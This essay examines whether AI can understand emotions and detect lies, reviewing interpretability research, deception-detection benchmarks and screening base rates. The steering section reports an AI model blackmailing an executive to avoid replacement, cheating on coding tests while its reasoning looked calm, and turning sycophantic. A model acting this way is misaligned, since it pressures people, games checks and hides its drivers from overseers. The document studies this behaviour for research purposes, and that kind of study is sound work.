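When a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature", a reader who has sat through a similar meeting can remember the hot face and the effort to keep a level voice. A language model has no such memory and no body. On one view, no amount of training can make up for this, because people understand others partly by simulating a fainter version of their reactions in their own bodies. For example, someone who sees a friend hit her thumb with a hammer winces and pulls back his own hand, and this reaction helps him know how she feels.

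People may plausibly understand feelings by simulating them, but this rules out machines only if there is no other way to understand a feeling, which is doubtful. A midwife who has never given birth may know very well how a woman in labour feels, having watched and listened to hundreds of others. A defender of simulation can reply that the midwife has known other kinds of pain and fear and builds on those, whereas a machine has nothing to build on. The dispute is then about whether a system can learn enough about feelings second-hand.

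### Is conversation too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that machines fail as soon as facial expression, gesture, posture or tone matters, because the knowledge needed to read these cues "cannot be learned without life experience". They see speech as a bodily activity, like reaching for a cup, in which speakers constantly adjust to the sound of their own voices and to the listener's face. They also argue that words get their meaning from bodily experience, as when a child learns "bitter" by tasting things while other people use the word. In their view, a listener interprets a remark by drawing on a whole life of habits, abilities, memories and aims, which machines lack.

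They add three mathematical reasons. Conversation fits no known type of mathematical model. It varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. And people leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine can't learn the right interpretation from the words alone.

Part of the first reason is that conversation lacks the Markov property, which holds when the next state of a process depends only on the present one. Picard's sketch of an emotion recogniser assumed this property, but language models don't assume that a reply depends only on the last remark. They calculate the probability of a text with *n* words (strictly, tokens) as

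P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ given *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ given *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on all the earlier text that the model can take in, so a remark from an hour ago can affect the prediction. The model can't account for an event from the speaker's childhood that the text doesn't mention, but a human stranger wouldn't know about it either.

Progress since 2019 also counts against the argument. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that no dialogue system had come close to human conversation, and that recordings of interviews and voice assistants would be little help in building one that did. People can now talk with voice systems about almost any topic, though these systems still don't meet Landgrebe and Smith's standard of a face-to-face conversation of any length in which the person never has to make allowances for the machine. Their strict claim may yet prove right, but a system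 could fall well short of that standard and still work out that someone is disappointed.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extend the argument to the whole brain, which they say is too complex for anyone to model in a form a computer could run. A reply to the book, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this shows only that such a model is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. The second point seems decisive for emotion. Landgrebe and Smith's earlier paper puts the global climate in the same class of systems as the brain, yet weather forecasters give useful advice with imperfect models of the atmosphere.

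### Knowing what a patient feels, and feeling with her

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021), by the philosophers and bioethicist Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, also argues from AI's lack of feelings, but its target is empathic AI in medicine and nursing. According to The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), the paper concludes that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral, because patients in distress deserve human empathy.

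Landgrebe and Smith predict that a machine will misread people, but the argument from empathy would apply even to a machine that read every patient correctly. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* expects AI to recognise emotions well, possibly better than people do, but says that current systems neither share feelings nor care about the person. On this view, a chatbot's expression of sorrow is untruthful, however well it is worded.

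Whether a system has feelings matters more in some jobs than in others. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes helping with practical care from providing therapy or treating a chronic illness over many years. In therapy and long-term treatment, patients who feel cared for tend to do better, and some researchers argue that patients must sense real feelings in the carer. But a machine could meet that condition by deceiving patients into believing it has feelings. The case against using it would then have to rest on the deception, or on what patients deserve, rather than on what the machine can't do.

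*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* replies that "it cannot feel" is a stricter test than health care applies to its own staff. In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an exhausted doctor may do both while feeling very little. Both sides can be right because they define empathy differently. Under either definition, not sharing a patient's feelings doesn't prevent a machine from *knowing* what they are.

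### Why predicting text favours emotion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, explains in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) how a machine might acquire that knowledge without a body. Language models learn to predict human writing, in which an angry customer sends a different message from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Keeping track of these states improves a model's predictions, so training pushes the model to do so.

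Suppose that in a story, a manager rejects a woman's proposal and later asks whether she has a minute. She may say she is busy if she is furious, or offer him coffee if she is relieved. To predict her answer, the network needs some internal quantity that differs between the two cases, but it doesn't need to be furious itself.

This partly answers the objection about unsaid meanings. A writer may never name the woman's anger, but a page later she slams a door, and a model that missed the anger will have given the slammed door too low a probability. The later text thus corrects the model's reading of the earlier text. But this argument shows only that representing emotion would be useful. A model might predict well enough from looser associations between words, and the only way to find out is to examine its internal workings.

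### How researchers found 171 emotion vectors

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that corresponded to particular emotions.

They began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, speech and circumstances. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations, starting at the 50th token of each story, by which point the emotion should have been apparent.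 For an emotion *e*, the emotion vector is

*v*(*e*) = (average activations for stories about *e*) − (average activations across all the emotions).

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, such as the short-story format. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations. They could then measure how strongly any new text activated each vector by checking how far the model's activations on that text pointed in the vector's direction.

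The vectors also worked on text other than the stories used to make them. In a large collection of other documents and conversations, the passages that most activated a vector illustrated the emotion it was meant to represent. The vectors also responded to emotions that a text only implied, as when a user says a coworker was promoted for a project the user built alone.

In the most convincing of these tests, a user says they took some amount of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Only the number changed between prompts, so the vectors can't have been responding merely to emotional vocabulary.

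The vectors also differed mainly along two dimensions, which correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81) and arousal (0.66) for the 45 emotions that could be compared. Sofroniew and colleagues say this didn't surprise them, and that a much simpler language program might show a similar pattern.

### Whose emotion is it?

To follow a conversation, a model has to keep the speakers distinct. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which a suitable reply would have a different emotional tone from the user's message. In one, the user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers compared the activity of the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the last token before the reply. The two patterns barely correlated (0.11). The pattern just before the reply predicted the reply's tone well (0.87), so by then the model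 had largely switched from the user's emotion to that of its answer. The "loving" vector rose at this point for all eight prompts.

In further tests on dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other party's. Neither set was specific to the user or to Claude, and the same directions appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". As far as they could find, the model has no special machinery for Claude's own emotions and represents them much as it would any other character's.

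The researchers also found no lasting mood. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a joke, but the vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The network can recover what a character was feeling from earlier text when that becomes relevant. The researchers did train a detector that identified a speaker's hidden emotion in 76% of specially written dialogues, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so they decided not to trust it.

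### What changed when researchers steered the vectors

A vector could track emotion without affecting anything the model does. To test this, the researchers "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model ran.

The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model would otherwise choose an activity half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one.

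In a second experiment, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version rarely blackmails anyone in such tests.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
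| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with "desperate" strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one such run, the model's written reasoning stayed composed, so someone reading it for emotion would have missed what was driving the behaviour.

Other results were less straightforward. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. A moderate amount of "angry" increased it, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which left it with no leverage.

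Steering can push a model into states it would seldom reach unaided, so these figures show that the vectors *can* change behaviour but are weaker evidence of how much they normally do. Without steering, the "desperate" vector tended to be more active on the versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail, which is some evidence that it affects behaviour normally too. Outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's internal numbers. But Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found emotion directions in other models and steered with them, so the basic finding is unlikely to be unique to Claude.

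### The grandfather in the lights

In one of the study's examples, a user believed that their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights and controlling the television. The model's reply first described the user as finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, then gently raised doubts. The "loving" vector was strongly active during the opening and less active during the doubts.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers steered the model on similar prompts. In one, a user says that their paintings predict the future and that they are now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed that the user test the belief by painting something specific, dating it and sealing it in front of a witness. With "loving" added, it told the user that they might have extraordinary intuition and called it a gift. With "loving" subtracted,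 it rejected the belief more bluntly than usual. Across all the prompts, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy, and subtracting them made it harsher. Such overly warm answers are also a safety problem.

The normal reply called the user's fear real and worth addressing, while the "loving" reply urged the user to stop fearing the gift. Steering changed how the model responded to the fear, but the model still recognized it.

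### Emotions, concepts or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning human-like patterns of expression and behaviour driven by its representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that it feels them. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even "functional" goes too far. In their view, the functions of emotions are to shape how a person interprets a situation and to reorganise how the person responds to it.

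On interpretation, they find partial support because Claude detects the emotional significance of a conversation in flexible ways, though their closing section calls this evidence "mixed". They have reservations because the study found one consistent vector per emotion, whereas brain imaging has found no consistent signature for fear or anger. They suspect that the vectors are learned concepts of emotions rather than emotional states.

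The reservation is weaker than it looks. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, which can be computed however much the stories differ. A stable *concept* of fear is also compatible with widely varying episodes of fear, and people have both according to the theory of constructed emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues present their results as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts, and the critics agree with them on that point.

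Goldenberg and Gross call the evidence on the second job "mixed" too, though most of what they say about it is negative. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these effects last as long as the episode does. Claude's vectors change what it writes, but each pass through the network has the same fixed structure, and Goldenberg and Gross see no narrowing of attention or lasting shift in motivation. They are right that the Anthropic study measured outputs and not these changes, but they infer from the network's design that the changes are absent, without measuring them either. A network with a fixed structure can still give some words more weight than others depending on the content, so researchers could test whether steering towards "afraid" makes the model attend more to threats.

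They also slightly misreport the blackmail experiment, attributing the 72% rate to adding "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together, when these were separate runs. The error doesn't affect their argument.

Goldenberg and Gross don't think a body is necessary. They say the absence of facial expressions, physiological arousal or even conscious feeling would not disqualify a language model, and they cite the collective fear of a threatened group, which has no single body. They object to how the system processes information.

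*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests an alternative that is more awkward for emotion modelling, which is that the directions may represent situations rather than emotions. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction that represents something like "trapped, with time running out" would look like one for "desperate". The method started from 171 emotion words and can't distinguish between the two readings. It would also miss any feature of the situation that those words don't capture.

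One of Anthropic's own examples fits this reading. When a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, the "terrified" vector becomes more active while the model is still processing the message. The user is in a terrifying situation but isn't terrified. Another result is evidence against this reading. When a text describes one person as calm and another as upset, a later reference to one of them reactivates the vector for that person's emotion but not the other's. If the vectors tracked only situations, they could not distinguish between two people in the same situation. But those texts named the emotions outright, which made the task easy.

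If the vectors partly represent situations, the model would be good at estimating what most people would feel but worse at noticing when a particular person feels differently. GPT-4 showed the same weakness when its answers matched those of outside readers more closely than those of the people who had lived through the events.

Other philosophers and researchers are still working out how closely the vectors resemble human emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that language models have a "limited but genuine" emotional organisation, which meets some of the published conditions for representing emotion but not others. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) asks whether the direction that matches human ratings of pleasantness also plays the role that valence plays in people. The preference experiment suggests that it partly does, since pleasant vectors made activities more attractive.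 The blackmail experiment offers less support, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors changed behaviour in the same direction.

### Anger in a face and anger in a voice

Claude's vectors came from written stories, but Landgrebe and Smith's strongest doubts were about faces, gestures and tone. A person who knows what anger is can recognise it in any of these. In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (August 2026), Zhao, Sun and colleagues tested whether multimodal models also use some of the same internal mechanisms for faces and voices.

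The researchers gave three open models photographs of faces and recordings of speech, and asked them to classify each one as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. Using the examples a model got right, they measured how often each artificial neuron (a single unit in the network) was active for each emotion. They scored each neuron by how much more often it was active for its top emotion than for the second, and selected the top 0.5% for each emotion. They did this separately for faces and voices. They then switched off the selected neurons and tested the model on new examples of the matching emotion.

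If the model handled faces and voices separately, switching off its "angry voice" neurons would not affect its recognition of angry faces. The table shows accuracy for the matching emotion, averaged over all five. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model and task | Unaltered | Face neurons off | Voice neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, faces | 60.5% | 34.7% | 42.4% | 60.2% |
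| Gemma 4, voices | 35.9% | 27.3% | 20.9% | 35.5% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, faces | 64.0% | 53.7% | 58.7% | 64.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, voices | 27.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, faces | 48.6% | 38.2% | 41.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, voices | 36.9% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 37.0% |

In all three models, switching off the voice neurons for an emotion impaired recognition of that emotion in faces, and switching off the face neurons impaired recognition of it in voices. Recognition of the other four emotions changed very little. Making the neurons more active improved recognition. Amplifying Gemma 4's voice neurons by half raised its recognition of the matching facial emotion from 60.5% to 67.4%. The sharing is only partial, since neurons selected from the same type of input usually had a larger effect, and the two sets had few neurons in common.

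The models did poorly on voices, which limits what anyone can conclude from the voice neurons. MiniCPM-o was right 27.5% of the time. If it picked at random among the options whenever it couldn't identify the right one, about two-thirds of its correct answers were luck, and the researchers used answers like those to select its voice neurons. The results for Gemma 4 are more reliable.

Many of the selected neurons were also in the later layers, where a model selects its answer, so some of them may help to choose "anger" from the list instead of detecting it. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and had the models answer with a letter, which rules out neurons that simply promote the word "anger" or a particular letter. The remaining neurons could still represent a general category of anger that the model reaches from either a face or a voice. That would be enough to support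 a claim about shared concepts. However, the task was expression recognition, and it did not test whether the people in the photographs were angry.

### Using someone else's heartbeat

A research team in Japan built a model that formed emotion concepts by combining images that 29 participants looked at, their heart rates and the words they used. The concepts agreed with the participants' own reports about 75% of the time. That figure is rough because the sample was so small, but the design is close to the theory of constructed emotion. The model needed measurements of the participants' bodies but had no body itself.

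This suggests that the body plays a smaller role than the simulation argument claims. For example, the language model that was given transcripts of spoken monologues could barely detect how worked up the speakers were. Having a body would not have given it that information, though a recording of the speaker's pulse might have.

There is good evidence that a system without a body can represent emotion concepts, distinguish one speaker's emotion from another's, and use those concepts in deciding what to write. The evidence is weaker that it represents what a particular person feels rather than what most people would feel in that situation. Experience of having a body might help with that, and a fair test would compare two otherwise similar systems, one of which had learned partly from its own sensations. Whether any of these models feels anything is a separate question that the existing experiments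 do not answer.

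## Can machines tell when a person is lying?

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead someone. To detect one, a machine has to estimate what a person believes, and feelings are only indirect evidence of that. Suppose a border guard asks two travellers whether they are carrying undeclared cash, and both sweat and stumble as they say no. The first is carrying cash and is afraid the guard will find it, while the second has none but is afraid because guards have disbelieved him before. A system that correctly inferred fear in both men still could not identify the liar. It would also miss a third traveller who has told the same lie many times and no longer feels anything when he tells it.

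Liars also try to look honest, whereas an angry driver seldom minds looking angry. If some movement reliably gave liars away, they would have a strong reason to learn to suppress it.

### Cues to deception

In *Cues to deception* (2003), the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues relate to lying. Many of the cues had only a weak link to lying or none that could be detected. On average, liars were more tense and less forthcoming than truthful people, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the more specific differences from the same review, including pressed lips, repeated words and fewer spontaneous corrections.

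Cues such as pressed lips and few corrections to a story are not unique to lying. People also press their lips when they are annoyed, and a truthful witness who has already told her story to four police officers will probably make few corrections the fifth time. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the worldwide belief that liars avoid eye contact is largely a myth, and liars are more likely to look an interviewer in the eye because they want to seem honest. The same cue can also mean different things in different people, or in one person at different times.

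DePaulo and colleagues found that the cues were stronger when people badly wanted to succeed, which could help a detector work in police interviews, where the stakes are high. But high stakes affect honest people too. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suggest that someone worried about their credibility may look tormented and anxious, like the popular picture of a liar, while telling the truth.

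### How well people do

Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people without special training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 54%. They correctly judged 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Accuracy of 54% is little help to someone judging one stranger, although Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect is respectable by the standards of social psychology.

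People were worst at detecting lies when they watched silent video. They did better with a written transcript, and adding video to sound made no significant difference. This counts against the idea that lies show in the face, although a machine might notice facial movements that people miss.

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tested two explanations for people's poor results. People may rely on the wrong cues, or there may be too few good cues to rely on. A machine could overcome the first problem by learning better cues, but not the second. People do rely on general impressions, since their judgments that someone is lying correlate at 0.59 with how incompetent the person seems. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes an analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truthful speakers who didn't. Most of the 158 cues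 are faint, which suggests that good cues are also scarce.

Weak cues can add up, as they can for anger, so a machine that measured dozens of them precisely and weighted each correctly might still detect lies better than people do, by a useful margin.

### How an automated detector works

The typical system that Guo and colleagues describe is built much like an emotion recogniser. Separate neural networks process the speaker's face, the voice, and measurements of behaviour such as action units and estimated emotions, and the system combines their results into one judgment. Other detectors use a transcript, alone or with the audio and video.

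During training, the developers show the system clips labelled as truthful or deceptive. If *p* is the probability that the system gives to "deceptive", its penalty for each clip is

−log(*p*) if the label is "deceptive", and −log(1 − *p*) if the label is "truthful".

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a deceptive clip is about 0.1 if the system gives deception a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The developers adjust the networks to reduce the total penalty. The formula doesn't define lying, so anything that separates deceptive clips from truthful ones will reduce the penalty. That could be a tense voice, but it could also be the lighting or one defendant's face, since chance differences like these are common in small datasets.

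### Where the labels come from

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, list the main video datasets, including T4-Deception, which they made themselves.

| Dataset | Speakers | Clips | Share labelled as lies | Type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Life Trials | 56 | 121 | 50% | False testimony in court |
| Bag of Lies | 35 | 325 | 50% | False description of a picture |
| MU3D | 80 | 320 | 50% | False account of liking or disliking someone |
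| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 | 82% | False description of an object, on a game show |
| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 | 54% | False story, on a game show |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | 67% | False occupation, on a game show |

The shares matter because a program that called every clip in Box of Lies a lie would be right 82% of the time.

Researchers know who lied in the laboratory and on game shows, but those lies are unlike the ones that police or border guards care about. The speakers in MU3D lied because researchers asked them to, and a game-show contestant who gets caught loses a round. Neither group fears prison, so a detector trained on data from these settings has little chance to learn how a frightened honest person differs from a frightened liar.

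The trial clips have real stakes but unreliable labels. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) explains that a clip is labelled "deceptive" after a guilty verdict and "truthful" after a not-guilty verdict or a later exoneration. If a jury convicts an innocent woman and she is never exonerated, her honest testimony is labelled deceptive. The verdicts may also depend partly on how people come across on the stand, since Bond and DePaulo quote American instructions that tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". A detector trained on verdicts could therefore learn to identify defendants whom juries disbelieve, whether or not they are lying.

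Another problem arises when the same speaker appears in both training and test clips. The 121 trial clips come from only 56 people, and only some of those people appear both lying and telling the truth. If a network was trained on two clips of a defendant labelled "deceptive", it can get a third right by recognising him. To rule this out, researchers have to keep all of a speaker's clips in either the training set or the test set.

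### Scores by dataset and type of input

The June 2025 evaluation by Miah and colleagues compared language models, multimodal models and older kinds of neural network on the trial clips, MU3D and 1,600 hotel reviews, half of which paid writers had invented. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 50% on each set.

| Model | Input | Trials | MU3D | Hotel reviews |
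|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown some examples | Words | 79.55 | 55.70 | 74.50 |
| Gemma 2, trained on the task | Words | 75.21 | 66.56 | 90.25 |
| LLaMA 3.1, trained on the task | Words | 69.63 | 57.74 | 92.25 |
| MERaLiON-AudioLLM, no examples | Sound | 66.94 | 49.06 | n/a |
| Qwen2VL, trained on the task | Video | 57.85 | 52.20 | n/a |
| Qwen2VL, trained on the task | Video and words | 71.90 | 56.25 | n/a |
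| Older network | Video | 82.09 | 54.06 | n/a |
| Older network | Video, sound and words | 83.47 | 60.41 | n/a |

The older network, working from video alone, classified about 82% of the trial clips correctly but only 54% of the MU3D clips. Miah and colleagues think this is because unrehearsed lies in court show in small movements, while the MU3D speakers could prepare and mask theirs. That may be part of the reason, but the network could also have been recognising defendants in the trial clips. The researchers balanced their training and test groups by label, which does not by itself keep all of one defendant's clips in the same group. Recognising the speaker would not help with MU3D, because each speaker alternated between lying and telling the truth.

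The same doubt applies to GPT-4o. It scored 71.69% on the trials with randomly chosen examples and 79.55% with examples chosen for their similarity to the transcript it was judging. The most similar transcript may well come from the same witness.

The multimodal models were poor at recognizing what the speakers did. One of them, LLaVA-NEXT-Video, described a woman's gestures as minimal when she was making complex movements with both hands. Miah and colleagues think one reason is that such models process only a few frames, while the older network received ten per second.

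The models' stated reasons also show how they go wrong. LLaMA 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of its judgments on MU3D and called all 16 speakers liars, but 11 of them were telling the truth. People are often vague in ordinary conversation. One truthful speaker said that she and her friends avoided someone because of "that whole reason", without saying what it was.

The models that scored high on hotel reviews had a narrower task, because the invented reviews resembled one another more than the lies in the other datasets did. These models may have learned how paid writers describe a hotel rather than how people write when they lie.

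### What happens on a new dataset

Researchers check whether a detector has learned something general by training it on some datasets and testing it on another. Huang and colleagues did this with their own system and with an earlier one called PECL.

| Test set | PECL, trained on the same set | PECL, trained on other sets | DecepGPT, trained on the same set | DecepGPT, trained on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
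| DOLOS | 64.75% | 54.51% | 73.23% | 63.46% |
| Bag of Lies | 59.51% | 51.25% | 63.46% | 59.62% |
| MU3D | 55.31% | 55.38% | 61.25% | 57.24% |

PECL's average fell from about 60% to 54%, and DecepGPT's from about 66% to 60%. Guo and colleagues had earlier tried many combinations of features, training methods and ways of merging face and voice, and their best average on unseen datasets was 59.69%. Datasets differ in their cameras, lighting, background noise and the lies people tell.

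DecepGPT's 60% in 2026 is thus hardly better than the best result of 2024, though the two studies used different collections of datasets. The comparison with people's 54% is just as rough, because people judged different statements. Machines may be slightly better than people at detecting lies, but they are too unreliable to be a safe basis for accusing anyone.

Detectors that read only words have the same difficulty with unfamiliar data. *UNIDECOR* (2023) trained language models on one collection of texts and tested them on others, where most did worse. Models did better when the collections were similar, such as two sets of reviews. In *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), classifiers that used linguistic cues averaged 50% accuracy on unseen English datasets, which is no better than guessing on balanced data. *SVC 2025* (2025), a competition for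 lie detectors, made performance on unseen datasets its main test.

Developers have also started training detectors to give reasons, since a bare verdict is of little use to an investigator. DecepGPT produces a report that lists cues in the video and sound, followed by an argument and a conclusion. AI models drafted the reports it was trained on, and people corrected them. *DeceptionX* (2026) also relied mainly on language models to write such explanations, with help from people. Huang and colleagues checked 100 of their system's reports against the videos. This is a good way to find frowns that the system made up, but it can't show that a real frown is evidence of a lie. Asking for reasons also lowered the scores of all of Miah and colleagues' models on the trial clips.

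### Biased judges

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in recordings were lying. The studies varied the model's persona, the length of the recordings, the setting and the proportion of liars. The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it answered "truth" 71.7% of the time in that setting. When people were being questioned about whether they had cheated, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying.

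Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one study the model correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. It caught most of the lies because it classified most people as lying, including most who told the truth. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its accuracy would be about 53%.

The same habit lowers accuracy far more when most people are honest. Markowitz and Levine also tested the model on interviews that human judges assess correctly more than 70% of the time. With a realistic proportion of liars, the model's accuracy was 15.9%. The human result suggests that people can do much better than 54% when an interview gives them useful information. Guo and colleagues describe research on questioning techniques that draw out differences between liars and truthful people, so the interviewer's questions may matter more than what a camera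 records.

Other models have the opposite bias. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and language models. People answered "truth" 59% to 64% of the time and the models 67% to 99%. GPT-4 also didn't raise the possibility of deception unless the researchers asked about it. Newer models may behave differently, but these results show why a buyer needs to know how often a detector is right about liars and how often it is right about honest people, rather than a single overall accuracy figure.

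### Screening 10,000 travellers

Suppose 10,000 travellers pass through a checkpoint and 100 of them (1%) lie. A detector that is right 75% of the time about both liars and truthful people would flag 75 of the liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 truthful travellers. Only 75 of the 2,550 people flagged, or about 3%, would be lying.

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of liars and truthful people, 75% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The difference comes entirely from the base rate of lying. If the detector's accuracy fell to 60%, as on an unfamiliar dataset, it would flag 60 liars and 3,960 truthful travellers. About 1.5% of the flagged travellers would then be lying, compared with 1% of all travellers.

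Even if a flag led only to a few more questions, ten minutes each for 2,550 people would take 425 hours, and 25 liars would still go unflagged. Giving everyone flagged a second test of the same accuracy would leave about 56 liars and 619 truthful people under suspicion, so about 8% of them would be lying. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a traveller whose nerves set off the first would probably set off the second too. For half of the flags to be correct in a single test that caught 75 liars, the detector would have to correctly clear about 99.2% of truthful travellers.

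The European Union funded a trial of this kind of screening, called iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019 with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Volunteers answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed small movements of their faces for signs of deceit. In an early test on about 30 people, who were told either to lie or to tell the truth, the system was right about three-quarters of the time. That is the accuracy assumed for the 10,000 travellers, but such a small, staged test gives almost no evidence of how the system would judge tired passengers at a real border.

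### The case of Melissa Lucio

Courts use human judgements of demeanour as evidence. In 2008, a Texas jury convicted Melissa Lucio of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Mariah, who Lucio said had fallen down stairs. A Texas Ranger who had interrogated Lucio told the jury that her slumped posture and lack of eye contact had convinced him she was guilty. Research on cues to lying gives no good reason to trust such a judgement. A mother whose child has just died may slump and look away whether or not she caused the death.

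Lucio is still on death row after 18 years. Texas Public Radio's *Appeals court rejects finding that Texas death row inmate Melissa Lucio is innocent* (2026) reports that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals stopped her execution in 2022 and told a lower court to review her claims. In 2024 her trial judge, Arturo Nelson, recommended that the appeals court declare her "actually innocent". The appeals court refused on 24 September 2026, with four of its nine judges dissenting. The majority held that Nelson had relied too heavily on her side's interpretation of the evidence. Her lawyer plans to appeal to the US Supreme Court.

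The judges argued mainly about medical evidence and a report that prosecutors had withheld. According to FOX 4's *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio’s bid for new trial*, the report recorded that several of Lucio's children supported her account of the fall and that her children denied she had physically abused them. Unlike Lucio's posture, such evidence bears on what happened to Mariah. But under the rule used to label the courtroom videos, a clip of Lucio testifying that her daughter fell would be labeled a lie, and the label would change to truthful if a court exonerated her.

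## Must an AI system read emotions to be safe with people?

A border system that can't tell a frightened liar from a frightened honest man should not accuse either of them. But a system that ignored fear or pain could also hurt people. For example, a physiotherapist might set a robot to exercise a patient's stiff shoulder by raising her arm to ninety degrees. If she winces at seventy and the robot hasn't been programmed to respond to wincing, it will keep raising her arm.

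The main argument that safety requires reading emotion is that instructions are incomplete, and people fill the gaps by watching one another. A pharmacist who sees that a customer looks confused will go over the dose again. A system that can't detect confusion, despair or drunkenness may follow its instructions exactly and still cause harm that a bystander would have foreseen.

The opposing argument is that detecting a feeling is only one way to prevent the harm. The robot could ask the patient whether it hurts, stop whenever her arm resists, give her a button to press, or leave the exercise to a nurse. Inferring feelings can also cause harm. A robot that mistakes effort for pain will keep stopping, and her shoulder won't improve. A chatbot that mistakes grief for suicidal intent might tell a widow to go to an emergency ward. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide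 risk assessment?* describes a test on veterans' cases in which GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, whatever the level of risk. The chatbots it covers, now old, judged very low and very high risk adequately but judged intermediate risk badly, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it.

Which argument is right depends largely on what the system does when it suspects something. Suppose that acting does an amount of good *B* if the suspicion is correct and an amount of harm *C* if it is wrong. If the probability that it is correct is *p*, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

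*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If the benefit of pausing for a patient in pain is 50 times the harm of a needless pause, the robot should pause whenever the chance of pain is above about 2%. A wince is ambiguous, but it is easily enough evidence to pause. Sending the police to someone's home can do real harm, so a system would need to be much surer before doing it.

### A lost job and a high bridge

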